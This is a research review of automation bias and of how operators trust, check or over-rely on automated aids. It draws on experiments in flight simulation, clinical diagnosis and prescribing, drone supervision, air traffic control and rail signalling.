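Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulation. They kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

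Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one student followed none. The 65% figure has no comparison group because the other students received no instructions.

The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right on 88, so a student who obeyed it blindly would have done about as well as the average student who had it. Since 94% of its instructions were right, the cost rule might even favour following them unchecked to concentrate on the joystick. But students with the aid were no better at tracking than the others, so they made no measurable use of the attention they saved.

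Participants underrated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. People can evidently know that a tool makes mistakes and still fail to look for them.

### Attention withdrawn from checking

Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that most automation bias occurs because operators give less attention to the raw data when a tool seems to be taking care of it. They may then miss an event that the tool doesn't report, or fail to compare its recommendation with the data. The strength of this effect depends on the person, the situation and the tool.

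Alternatively, operators might examine all the evidence but give the machine's opinion too much weight. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested these explanations by recording which evidence people looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, they had to find its cause and order the right repair. An aid displayed a diagnosis to 42 of them. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. To do so, a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which showed its reading for ten seconds. Most faults took two to four readings to confirm, and the researchers could tell from the computer's log whether a student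 had opened all of them.

After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students using it accepted the error. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The students with the aid had been checking its earlier diagnoses, opening about 93% of the necessary readings. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 7 had skipped some of the necessary readings, but 11 had opened them all.

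### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

The time students spent on each reading suggests that many of those 11 did not take in what they saw. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who accepted it spent no more time than they had on correct diagnoses. This difference doesn't explain why only some students noticed the contradiction, because anyone who notices one will naturally look for longer.

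In a second experiment, with 88 other students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student responded to a wrong diagnosis, then asked the student what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had skipped necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much too low. Only one of the eleven knew that the evidence contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 had similar trouble remembering.

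Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence needed to reject it. This group is small, and some of them may have seen the readings correctly but later remembered them in a way that fitted their decision. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that, after simulated flights, airline pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

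*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger test, in which 120 medical students in their last two years of study prescribed medicines for imaginary patients. Each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. Sometimes the students had no alerts, sometimes a correct alert, and sometimes faulty alerts that missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. They could open a drug reference at any time and were told to believe it if it conflicted with an alert.

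| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty | 78% | 64% |

The students made many more errors of both kinds with faulty alerts than with no alerts. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) analyses how the same students used the drug reference. When they opened it, they spent 34% of their time reading it with no alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with faulty alerts. Even among students who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 46% obeyed the alert.

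Some of these failures had nothing to do with automation. Without alerts, 35% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine despite having opened the entry that warned against it, compared with 46% when the alerts were faulty. Medical students may misunderstand a drug reference, but that explanation is less convincing for the life-support experiment, where nearly everyone without an aid found the fault.

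*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow a tool without consulting easily accessible contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. The students who opened the right reading without taking it in fit neither description. An employer who monitored only which screens they opened would conclude that they had checked properly.

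### When the check itself is hard

The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias in people doing a single task, although many researchers had believed it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. The single tasks were typically diagnoses rather than monitoring, and it was hard to verify whether the tool was right. Lyell and Coiera propose that bias grows with this difficulty, which they call verification complexity. Doing several tasks at once would then be one way of making outputs harder to check.

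The evidence for this idea is limited. Lyell and Coiera found that studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few tested it statistically against a group without the tool. The life-support experiment offers some support. Students completed 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to confirm a diagnosis, and 91% when they also had to adjust the system to tell two faults apart. On those hardest faults, students whose aid would carry out the whole repair skipped the most steps. But these figures measure how completely students checked correct diagnoses, not how often they accepted wrong ones.

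In the prescribing experiment, harder cases did not increase automation bias. Students obeyed 64% of false alerts when they had eight medicines to prescribe and 69% when they had three. But this is a weak test of verification complexity, because students could refute a false alert by reading one entry in the drug reference, however many medicines they had to prescribe.

Overload may not be the main reason operators miss errors. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who prescribed a dangerous medicine had a lower cognitive load than those who caught the error. The students who missed it may not have been trying very hard.

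### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Improving a tool can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Manzey and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which correct outputs raise trust and reduce checking. Skipping a check rarely has bad consequences, which encourages the operator to skip the next one. An operator who checks 50 outputs per shift would find about five errors each shift if the tool were wrong 10% of the time, but only one every 20 shifts if it were wrong 0.1% of the time.

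Operators may still accept fewer errors from the better tool, even if they catch a smaller share of them. Suppose one tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 outputs and its operators accept 20% of those errors, which is 20 errors. If a better tool is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 outputs and its operators accept 80% of those errors, they accept 8. With these invented figures, the better tool does more harm only if its accepted errors are, on average, more than 2.5 times as serious.

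Manzey and colleagues tested the feedback loop in their second experiment. The aid gave students either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and half of the students had also seen it fail once at the start.

| Had the aid failed before? | Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

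A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to accept the wrong one. This counts against the simplest version of the loop, although 20 correct diagnoses in two hours are hardly comparable to years of reliable service. Seeing an earlier failure made a clearer difference, as only 2 of 44 students who had seen one accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had not. The early failure also lowered trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but these students kept checking more thoroughly until the end.

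Better tools also tend to take over more of the job. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, from tools that gather or analyse information to tools that choose an action or carry it out. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the criteria for choosing these studies reasonable.

For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked, but −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the job by hand. In experiments that compared tools that only analyse information with tools that also choose an action, the average after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of these experiments measured performance after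 a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group.

The meta-analysis shows that heavy automation can leave people badly prepared to take over after a breakdown, but taking over is different from spotting a wrong output. In the life-support experiment, the aid that only gave a diagnosis misled 43% of students, the one that also listed what to do misled 50%, and the one that carried out the repair misled 36%. These differences were not statistically significant. But Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which wrong advice about ice on an aircraft did more harm when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified the type of icing. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can predict performance in a complex workplace from experiments like these.

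### Professionals who receive wrong AI advice

Most of the participants so far were students with little at stake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten AI ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

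| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how well they work with a real system.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested chatbot advice in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's diagnostic recommendations (from GPT-4o) and other sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into ChatGPT's recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT,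 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given correct advice scored 85%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over six cases, of which three contained errors. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the difference on them would be about 28 points. The researchers planted the errors, so it matters little that the model is old.

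Both experiments compared wrong advice with correct advice, which may have raised scores, so neither shows how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its baseline. This harm may not be specific to advice from machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

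Planted errors are also far more common than a good tool's errors, and they may fall on cases that doctors would otherwise find easy, whereas a real model's errors may fall on cases that people also find hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 aided readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of these. Those matches don't all show blind acceptance, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the model but gave its wrong diagnosis when aided.

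Those 12 cases are still a substantial share of the errors that the pathologists could have caught. Without the model, they had been right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and they gave up their correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one in at least 31% of those 39. However, 477 readings changed from wrong to right with the model's help.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, puts the frequency of automation bias at about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. It did seem to make the bias more severe. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. Several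 of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the outcome and good reason to hurry.

Clinicians may not notice when a tool has misled them. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. They felt more confident and less mentally burdened with the chatbot, even on cases where it led them to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

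### Do experience, training or accountability protect people?

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 37 percentage points among very experienced radiologists and by 60 among inexperienced ones. Very experienced radiologists may have a firmer opinion of the image to compare with the AI's suggestion.

General training on AI is not enough either. All 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with 72 trained doctors. Ratings of how far to trust each recommendation raised their scores by 7.6 percentage points, so training had left room for improvement.

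More specific warnings have had mixed results. In another experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students who learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. None of this training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction and having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error.

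Letting people see a tool fail may work better than warning them that it can. In the life-support experiment, every student had heard that the aid could be wrong, but those who had seen it fail accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses. The benefit lasted up to two hours of simulated work, but the experiment did not test whether it would last through months of correct outputs.

Holding people responsible for the outcome does not reliably make them check. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job candidates with an AI system, participants made responsible for the decision spent an average of 55 seconds on one set of detailed information, compared with 48 seconds in the control group. Participants who knew the system made errors spent 74 seconds on the same information, but only about half as long as the control group on the less detailed level. Times varied so widely within each group that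 these averages are weak evidence.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so an employer can't expect the same result from telling operators that they are responsible.

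## What happens when reliable and unreliable information share a display?

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a single aid, but operators at work usually have several. An air traffic controller's screen can show radar positions, predicted flight paths and conflict warnings, and some of these are wrong more often than others. After one proves wrong, the operator has to decide how far to trust the rest.

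Operators with component-specific trust judge each aid by its own record, so they lose trust only in the unreliable one, while operators with system-wide trust treat the aids as one unit and lose trust in the others too. For example, a nurse who has heard many false alarms from an oxygen sensor might respond to the heart monitor as promptly as before, or might start to doubt it too.

### Experiments with two, four and eight gauges

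Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people trust each automated aid separately or trust the system as a whole. Thirty-six people followed a moving target, as if flying a drone, while watching two gauges. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time and that people could follow or ignore them. Keller and Rice concluded that people combined their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system.

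When operators combine the aids in this way, they trust a good aid too little and a poor one too much. The table shows how large each mistake would be if operators averaged the reliability of all their aids, when one is right 70% of the time and the others are always right.

| Number of aids | Average reliability | Good aids underrated by | Poor aid overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
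| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

With more good aids, simple averaging would do less harm to trust in each of them, but it would hide the poor one better.

In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time, and measured how often people agreed with the aids. Any disagreement with a 100% reliable aid was a mistake. Information about the aids and feedback improved overall performance, but the agreement rates still showed largely system-wide trust. Rice and colleagues also describe a four-gauge experiment in which people had no second task and the errors were misses. Distrust still spread, so neither false alarms nor a second task seems necessary for it to spread.

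In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges, each with an automated aid. Seven aids were always right, and the other was right 70% of the time and gave either false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error made people depend less on the perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect and reduced both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues had found that false alarms from a single aid also reduced both. They attributed this to false alarms being conspicuous and annoying, which could also explain the results here.

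Rice and colleagues conclude that people group their aids together however many there are. But the practical effect depends on how much operators underrate the good aids as a result. An operator who underrates seven good aids by 4 points will hardly behave differently, while one who underrates them by 15 points may start checking them all. A large enough experiment can detect either difference, so finding an effect with eight gauges doesn't show that it would matter in a control room.

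### One faulty drone among four

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report on research for the US Air Force, Shaw (2022) describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. The drones flew to their targets without help, and an automatic system labelled the vehicle in each photograph as enemy or friendly. Students could accept the label straight away or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, the labels from all four drones were always right, and for others, the labels from one drone were right only 70% of the time. Some students also learned each drone's accuracy beforehand and received feedback after every answer.

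Students who had a faulty drone but no such information gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally. This can waste time. If each drone photographs ten targets, a student who checks only the faulty drone spends at most 25 seconds looking at photographs, while one who checks all four may spend 100 seconds. The student finds no errors in the extra 75 seconds, because the other three drones are always right. But these students could only learn that by looking at photographs, so it was sensible for them to check every drone at first.

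The informed students' trust ratings matched the drones' real accuracy better than the uninformed students' ratings did, but their performance was only slightly better and followed a similar pattern. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, appear to describe the same experiment. They report that students with a faulty drone and performance information were less accurate, checked more often and for longer, and rated the accurate drones as less trustworthy. The two accounts are compatible, because information can help people identify the faulty drone without fully restoring their trust in the others.

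The extra checks may have caused some of the mistakes. A student who looks briefly at a photograph will sometimes misread it and overrule a correct label. When a drone's labels are always right, checking them can't improve the student's answers and may make them worse.

In the newest of these experiments, reported in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), people monitored two drones while also managing an automated collision avoidance aid. Here too, an unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

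### When distrust stays with the faulty aid

Earlier research had found that people's trust can be specific to one component of a system. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, one of three subsystems occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly, and people's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. Muir and Moray, also using a simulated plant, found that distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component.

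Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, discuss why some studies find system-wide trust and others find component-specific trust, drawing partly on a 2020 review by Lopez and Pak. The studies that found system-wide trust tended to restrict how people could use the aids, through time limits, a hard main task or a second task. Overloaded people may see no choice but to depend on the whole system. Most studies tested undergraduates who had little experience with the system. Only three studies lasted several days, including two by Lee and Moray, and these are among the few that found component-specific trust.

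Workload can't be the whole explanation, because distrust also spread in the four-gauge experiment even without a second task. Experience is a plausible alternative, but the longer studies also used different systems and tasks. To separate these influences, researchers would have to keep the same people on the same gauges for several days and see whether their distrust narrowed to the faulty one.

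Lopez and colleagues tried to make aids easier to tell apart by giving them separate voices. Eighty-two students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with a different name and voice. All the lighting worked perfectly for 12 rounds. For the next 48 rounds, the living room lighting worked only 60% of the time. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each stage.

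| Lighting | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (became faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, it fell for the living room but rose for the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues see this rise as a sign of system-wide trust, because opinions of the working rooms changed when a different room became faulty. But if distrust had spread, trust in the working rooms would have fallen. Perhaps they looked better next to a bad one. Lopez and colleagues also consider that students may still have been learning how good the lighting was, since they had rated perfectly working lights at under 50.

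The students' behaviour did not clearly follow their ratings. They used the assistant less for the living room and more for the other rooms, and the number of voices did not significantly change this pattern. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, similarly found that the trust ratings of 17 military aviators did not predict how much they used the automation. A questionnaire can therefore measure whether distrust has spread without predicting whether the operator will check more.

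In an experiment for a 2023 master's thesis, people supervised three automated tasks that looked different and did different jobs. When one task became unreliable, trust fell only in that task. This fits the idea that distrust spreads mainly between similar aids, but coding problems in another task compromised the results.

### Which conditions favour the spread of distrust?

Distrust seems most likely to spread between similar aids, but making them look different doesn't prevent this on its own. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which some people supervised four drones that looked alike, and others supervised four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Distrust spread in both groups. People may have noticed the differences but still thought of all four as drones doing the same job.

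Similarity of function may therefore matter more than similarity of appearance. The gauges all did the same kind of job, as did the drones, while the subsystems of a pasteurisation plant do different jobs. However, none of these studies varied function while keeping workload, display and length of practice the same.

Distrust can also spread between different kinds of devices when people know almost nothing else about them. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. People who read that version had less trust in the masks and in other devices on the aircraft, including the autopilot and the landing gear. Winter, Rice and Reid had found the same spread among European participants with a similar story in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. In a second survey by Rice and colleagues, 120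 people imagined driving a rental car, and a false low-fuel warning lowered their trust in devices such as the cruise control and the brakes. In both surveys by Rice and colleagues, people who felt more negatively about failures of automation lost more trust in the devices that had not failed.

These passengers and drivers didn't know how the other devices had performed in the past, so one fault was nearly all the evidence they had. A faulty mask system might also mean that the airline maintains its aircraft badly. An operator can have an equally good reason to doubt a second aid if it depends on the same sensor or data feed as the first.

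For example, suppose two aids share a feed that has a 5% chance of being bad, and each aid is wrong in 30% of cases on a bad feed and 2% on a good one. Initially, the operator should expect the second aid to be wrong about 3% of the time. If the first aid makes an error, the chance that the feed is bad rises to 44%, and the operator should expect the second aid to be wrong about 14% of the time. But if the second aid then gives ten correct outputs in a row, the chance of a bad feed drops below 3%.

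Separate feedback on each aid should therefore remove this reasonable kind of distrust fairly quickly, because operators can't easily tell which aid is at fault without it. But the informed students in the drone experiment knew how accurate each drone was and still performed worse when one was faulty, so suspicion of a shared cause can't explain all of the effect. They may have found it hard to remember four separate records while also identifying targets.

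### A prediction drawn beside raw data

A display can also show a prediction next to raw data that would reveal an error in the prediction. Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, tested this arrangement with pilots who had to steer around a second aircraft in a flight simulator. The pilots' traffic display showed the actual state of both aircraft and their predicted paths.

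In the first experiment, adding layers of prediction improved the pilots' performance and lowered their ratings of mental workload. Their performance on a second task gave no sign that the busier display kept them looking down for longer instead of at the view outside.

In the second experiment the predictor was occasionally wrong, and the pilots knew how reliable it was. Wickens and colleagues assumed that how pilots divided their attention between the predictor symbol and the raw data reflected their trust in the predictor. Its errors harmed performance somewhat, particularly when it wrongly forecast a more complicated conflict. These errors would not have harmed a pilot who ignored the symbol, so Wickens and colleagues inferred that the pilots gave it substantial attention. They also concluded that the pilots divided their attention fairly well, given how reliable the symbol was.

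The harm to performance could have come from pilots blindly following the wrong predictions, or from delay, since a pilot who notices that the symbol and the raw data disagree needs time to decide which to believe. The harm also doesn't prove that the pilots trusted the symbol too much. When a prediction is usually right, giving it a lot of attention can be the best policy even though it leads to some losses.

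An error also takes time to show up in raw data. An aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 2.5 nautical miles in 30 seconds. If the predicted heading is wrong by 10 degrees, the aircraft will then be only about 0.4 nautical miles from its predicted position. A pilot who waits for the difference to become obvious loses much of the time the prediction was meant to provide.

Agreement between the two sources can also mislead. A computer may calculate the prediction from the same position data that the display shows. If those data are wrong, the current position and the prediction will both be wrong but will still agree. Comparing them can reveal errors in the prediction itself, such as a missed turn, but not errors in the data behind it. The pilot would need a separate source, such as a radio report from the other aircraft, to find those.

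### How controllers learn where a tool fails

Experienced operators may trust a tool in some situations and doubt it in others, which is a finer distinction than system-wide or component-specific trust implies. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed air traffic controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also talked with 12 controllers, for an hour on average, and with instructors at a training college.

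One controller described a tool that marked possible conflicts when a controller wanted an aircraft to climb. It could overload users with warnings, and "at least half" of the conflicts it marked were never real, so controllers had to become good at weeding out the false ones. Another controller said 90% of what the tool did was "spot on", but remembered where it had caused trouble before and watched those situations without fully trusting it.

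The two estimates don't necessarily conflict. Procter and Rouncefield withhold the names of the tools, so the controllers may have been talking about different ones. The controllers may also have been counting different things, since a tool can be right in 90% of cases even if half its warnings are false.

Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool can be trusted "trust contours", after the contour lines on a map. It is an example of what Lee and See call specificity. The controllers keep adjusting these contours as they use the tool and talk to colleagues.

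Knowing which situations tend to produce false warnings can help a controller judge which warnings to trust. In an invented example, 50 of 100 warnings are real, and the controller recognises a type of situation that accounts for 40 of the false warnings but only 2 of the real ones. In that type of situation, only 2 of 42 warnings are real, or about 5%. Of the other 58 warnings, 48 are real, so their precision is 83% instead of 50%.

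Under the cost rule and the earlier figures, those 42 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, are worth checking in a quiet period but not in a busy one. Ignoring them all would save the controller a lot of work, but it would also mean ignoring two real conflicts. Knowing where a tool usually fails therefore helps people decide where to check, but doesn't always make it safe to skip the check.

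*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers check their tools. They recognise unusual cases in which a tool needs checking, either from their own experience or from what colleagues have told them. They also use what they know about how the tool works, and when in doubt they compare its output with that of other tools. They are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

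This practice is quite different from judging a whole system by its worst part. Controllers do better than the people in the gauge experiments, possibly because they use the same tools for years, know the traffic, and can learn the patterns in many of the errors. If a tool made errors entirely at random, even a very experienced controller could not learn when to doubt it.

However, interviews and observation can't show how accurately controllers judge when a tool is reliable. People remember occasions when a tool misled them, but they may not realise that a warning they dismissed was real if the aircraft passed safely anyway. Procter and Rouncefield argue that tools need not be perfect to be useful, because controllers can learn to work around their faults. The safety of air traffic control is consistent with this, but it also depends on procedures, colleagues and the systems on board aircraft.

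### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, used observation and a questionnaire to study signallers in four UK rail signalling centres. The signallers worked with Automatic Route Setting, a program that sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which trains get priority when some are late. It does not show in advance which route it will set, so signallers have to predict this from experience. They can switch it off altogether, disable it on one section of track or set a route before it does.

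Balfe and colleagues observed 21 signallers, three of them twice, for 90 minutes at a time and recorded their activity every five seconds. All the signallers had at least five years' experience with the program. On average, they spent 48% of the time monitoring and 9% intervening. Quiet time, such as talking to colleagues about other matters, took up 22%. Nobody left the workstation for as long as three minutes.

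Monitoring is broader than checking, because signallers also have to know where the trains are. Signallers sat back for more than half of the time they spent monitoring. Observers could not tell how much attention the signallers were paying, but they often intervened after sitting back, so they were evidently taking in some of what they saw. Sitting back may be a way to save effort when little is likely to go wrong.

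The signallers all agreed that the program performed well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the signallers adjust their trust to the situation and take manual control, or block the program, where it is weak. This adds to their workload during disruption, when the program helps least.

Balfe and colleagues also compared signallers who intervened often with those who did so rarely, allowing for differences between workstations. The eight who intervened least were more likely than the five who intervened most to say they understood how the program worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought it was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that in real safety-critical work, understanding may matter more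 than reliability or competence, which laboratory studies had emphasised.

The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Laboratory researchers deliberately vary an aid's reliability, but these signallers all used the same kind of program. They therefore had less reason to differ in their views of its competence, even if competence strongly affects trust. Signallers might still intervene often with a poor program that they all understood.

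The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Balfe and colleagues compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of behaviour, which makes 57 comparisons. About three of these would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. They found nine significant results, seven of them for intervention, so there probably is some connection, but any single result could be a fluke. The direction of cause is also unclear. Signallers may leave the program alone because they understand it, or they may believe they understand it because they leave it alone and so rarely test that belief.

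Individual signallers' habits also varied somewhat. Balfe and colleagues observed three signallers twice. One behaved almost identically both times, and another behaved differently when there was disruption. The third intervened much more on one day than on another, at the same workstation and with trains running smoothly. A single 90-minute observation may therefore be a poor guide to how often someone usually intervenes.

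The signallers who monitored the automation least did not report significantly more trust in it than those who monitored it most, whereas Muir and Moray had found that people monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Signallers have to keep track of the trains anyway, so monitoring may be a normal part of the job rather than a sign of distrust.

### Learning, sharing and software updates

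Operators need many examples to learn where a tool fails, and rare failures provide few. If one kind of false warning occurs 100 times a year in a room of 50 controllers, each controller will see it about twice. A controller relying only on their own experience could easily take years to recognise the pattern.

Sharing experience speeds this up. UK controllers work in watches, groups that follow the same shift pattern. One controller told Procter and Rouncefield about watching which shortcuts colleagues use or avoid, and talking about why. This spreads knowledge that may not be in any manual, but it can also spread mistakes. A controller who hears that a certain warning is always false may stop checking it without seeing the evidence. Watches also differ somewhat in how they use the same tools, so what a controller learns may depend on which watch they join.

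UK controllers must also control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the approval to do the job. This rule protects their general skill rather than their knowledge of any one tool, but the same hours let them compare the tool with real traffic. If future systems controlled the traffic and people only supervised, controllers would get less of this practice. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles, keeping some hands-on work and training controllers in the limits of new systems. They also argue that designers should not leave all the adapting to controllers.

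Mercer and colleagues expected changes in a tool's prediction errors to disrupt what controllers learn about it. A software update might have a similar effect, because it can outdate the knowledge a controller has built up over years about which information is reliable.

For example, an older version of the conflict alert from the beginning of this reference ignores planned level-offs, so controllers learn that its warnings about a climbing aircraft are usually false. Imagine 100 such warnings, of which 98 are false and 2 are real because the pilot misheard the instruction. A controller who dismisses them all is right 98 times. The new version uses the altitude that the pilot has selected, so it no longer gives the 98 false warnings but still gives the 2 real ones. A controller who keeps dismissing every warning will now be wrong each time, although the tool has improved.

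An update can also introduce errors in situations where the tool used to be reliable. If the new fault is rare, a controller may work many shifts before seeing it, and may meanwhile tell newer colleagues that they can trust the tool in those situations.

Controllers who know why a tool fails can adjust better when it is updated than those who only remember when it fails. A controller who knows that the old alert did not account for level-offs can work out what will change once it receives the selected altitude, while one who has only learned to dismiss warnings about climbing aircraft has no reason to stop dismissing them.

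## What happens at work when most alerts are false?

Controllers can learn which of a tool's warnings to doubt, partly because many of the others are real. In some hospitals and control rooms, nearly every alert is false or calls for no action. The cry-wolf experiments suggest that people there will respond late or not at all. But Wickens and colleagues found no such effect among US controllers, whose conflict alerts were false slightly less than half the time.

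### Alarms in intensive care

A monitor beside each intensive-care bed tracks the patient's heartbeat, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level. It raises an alarm when a reading passes a set limit or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 adult intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

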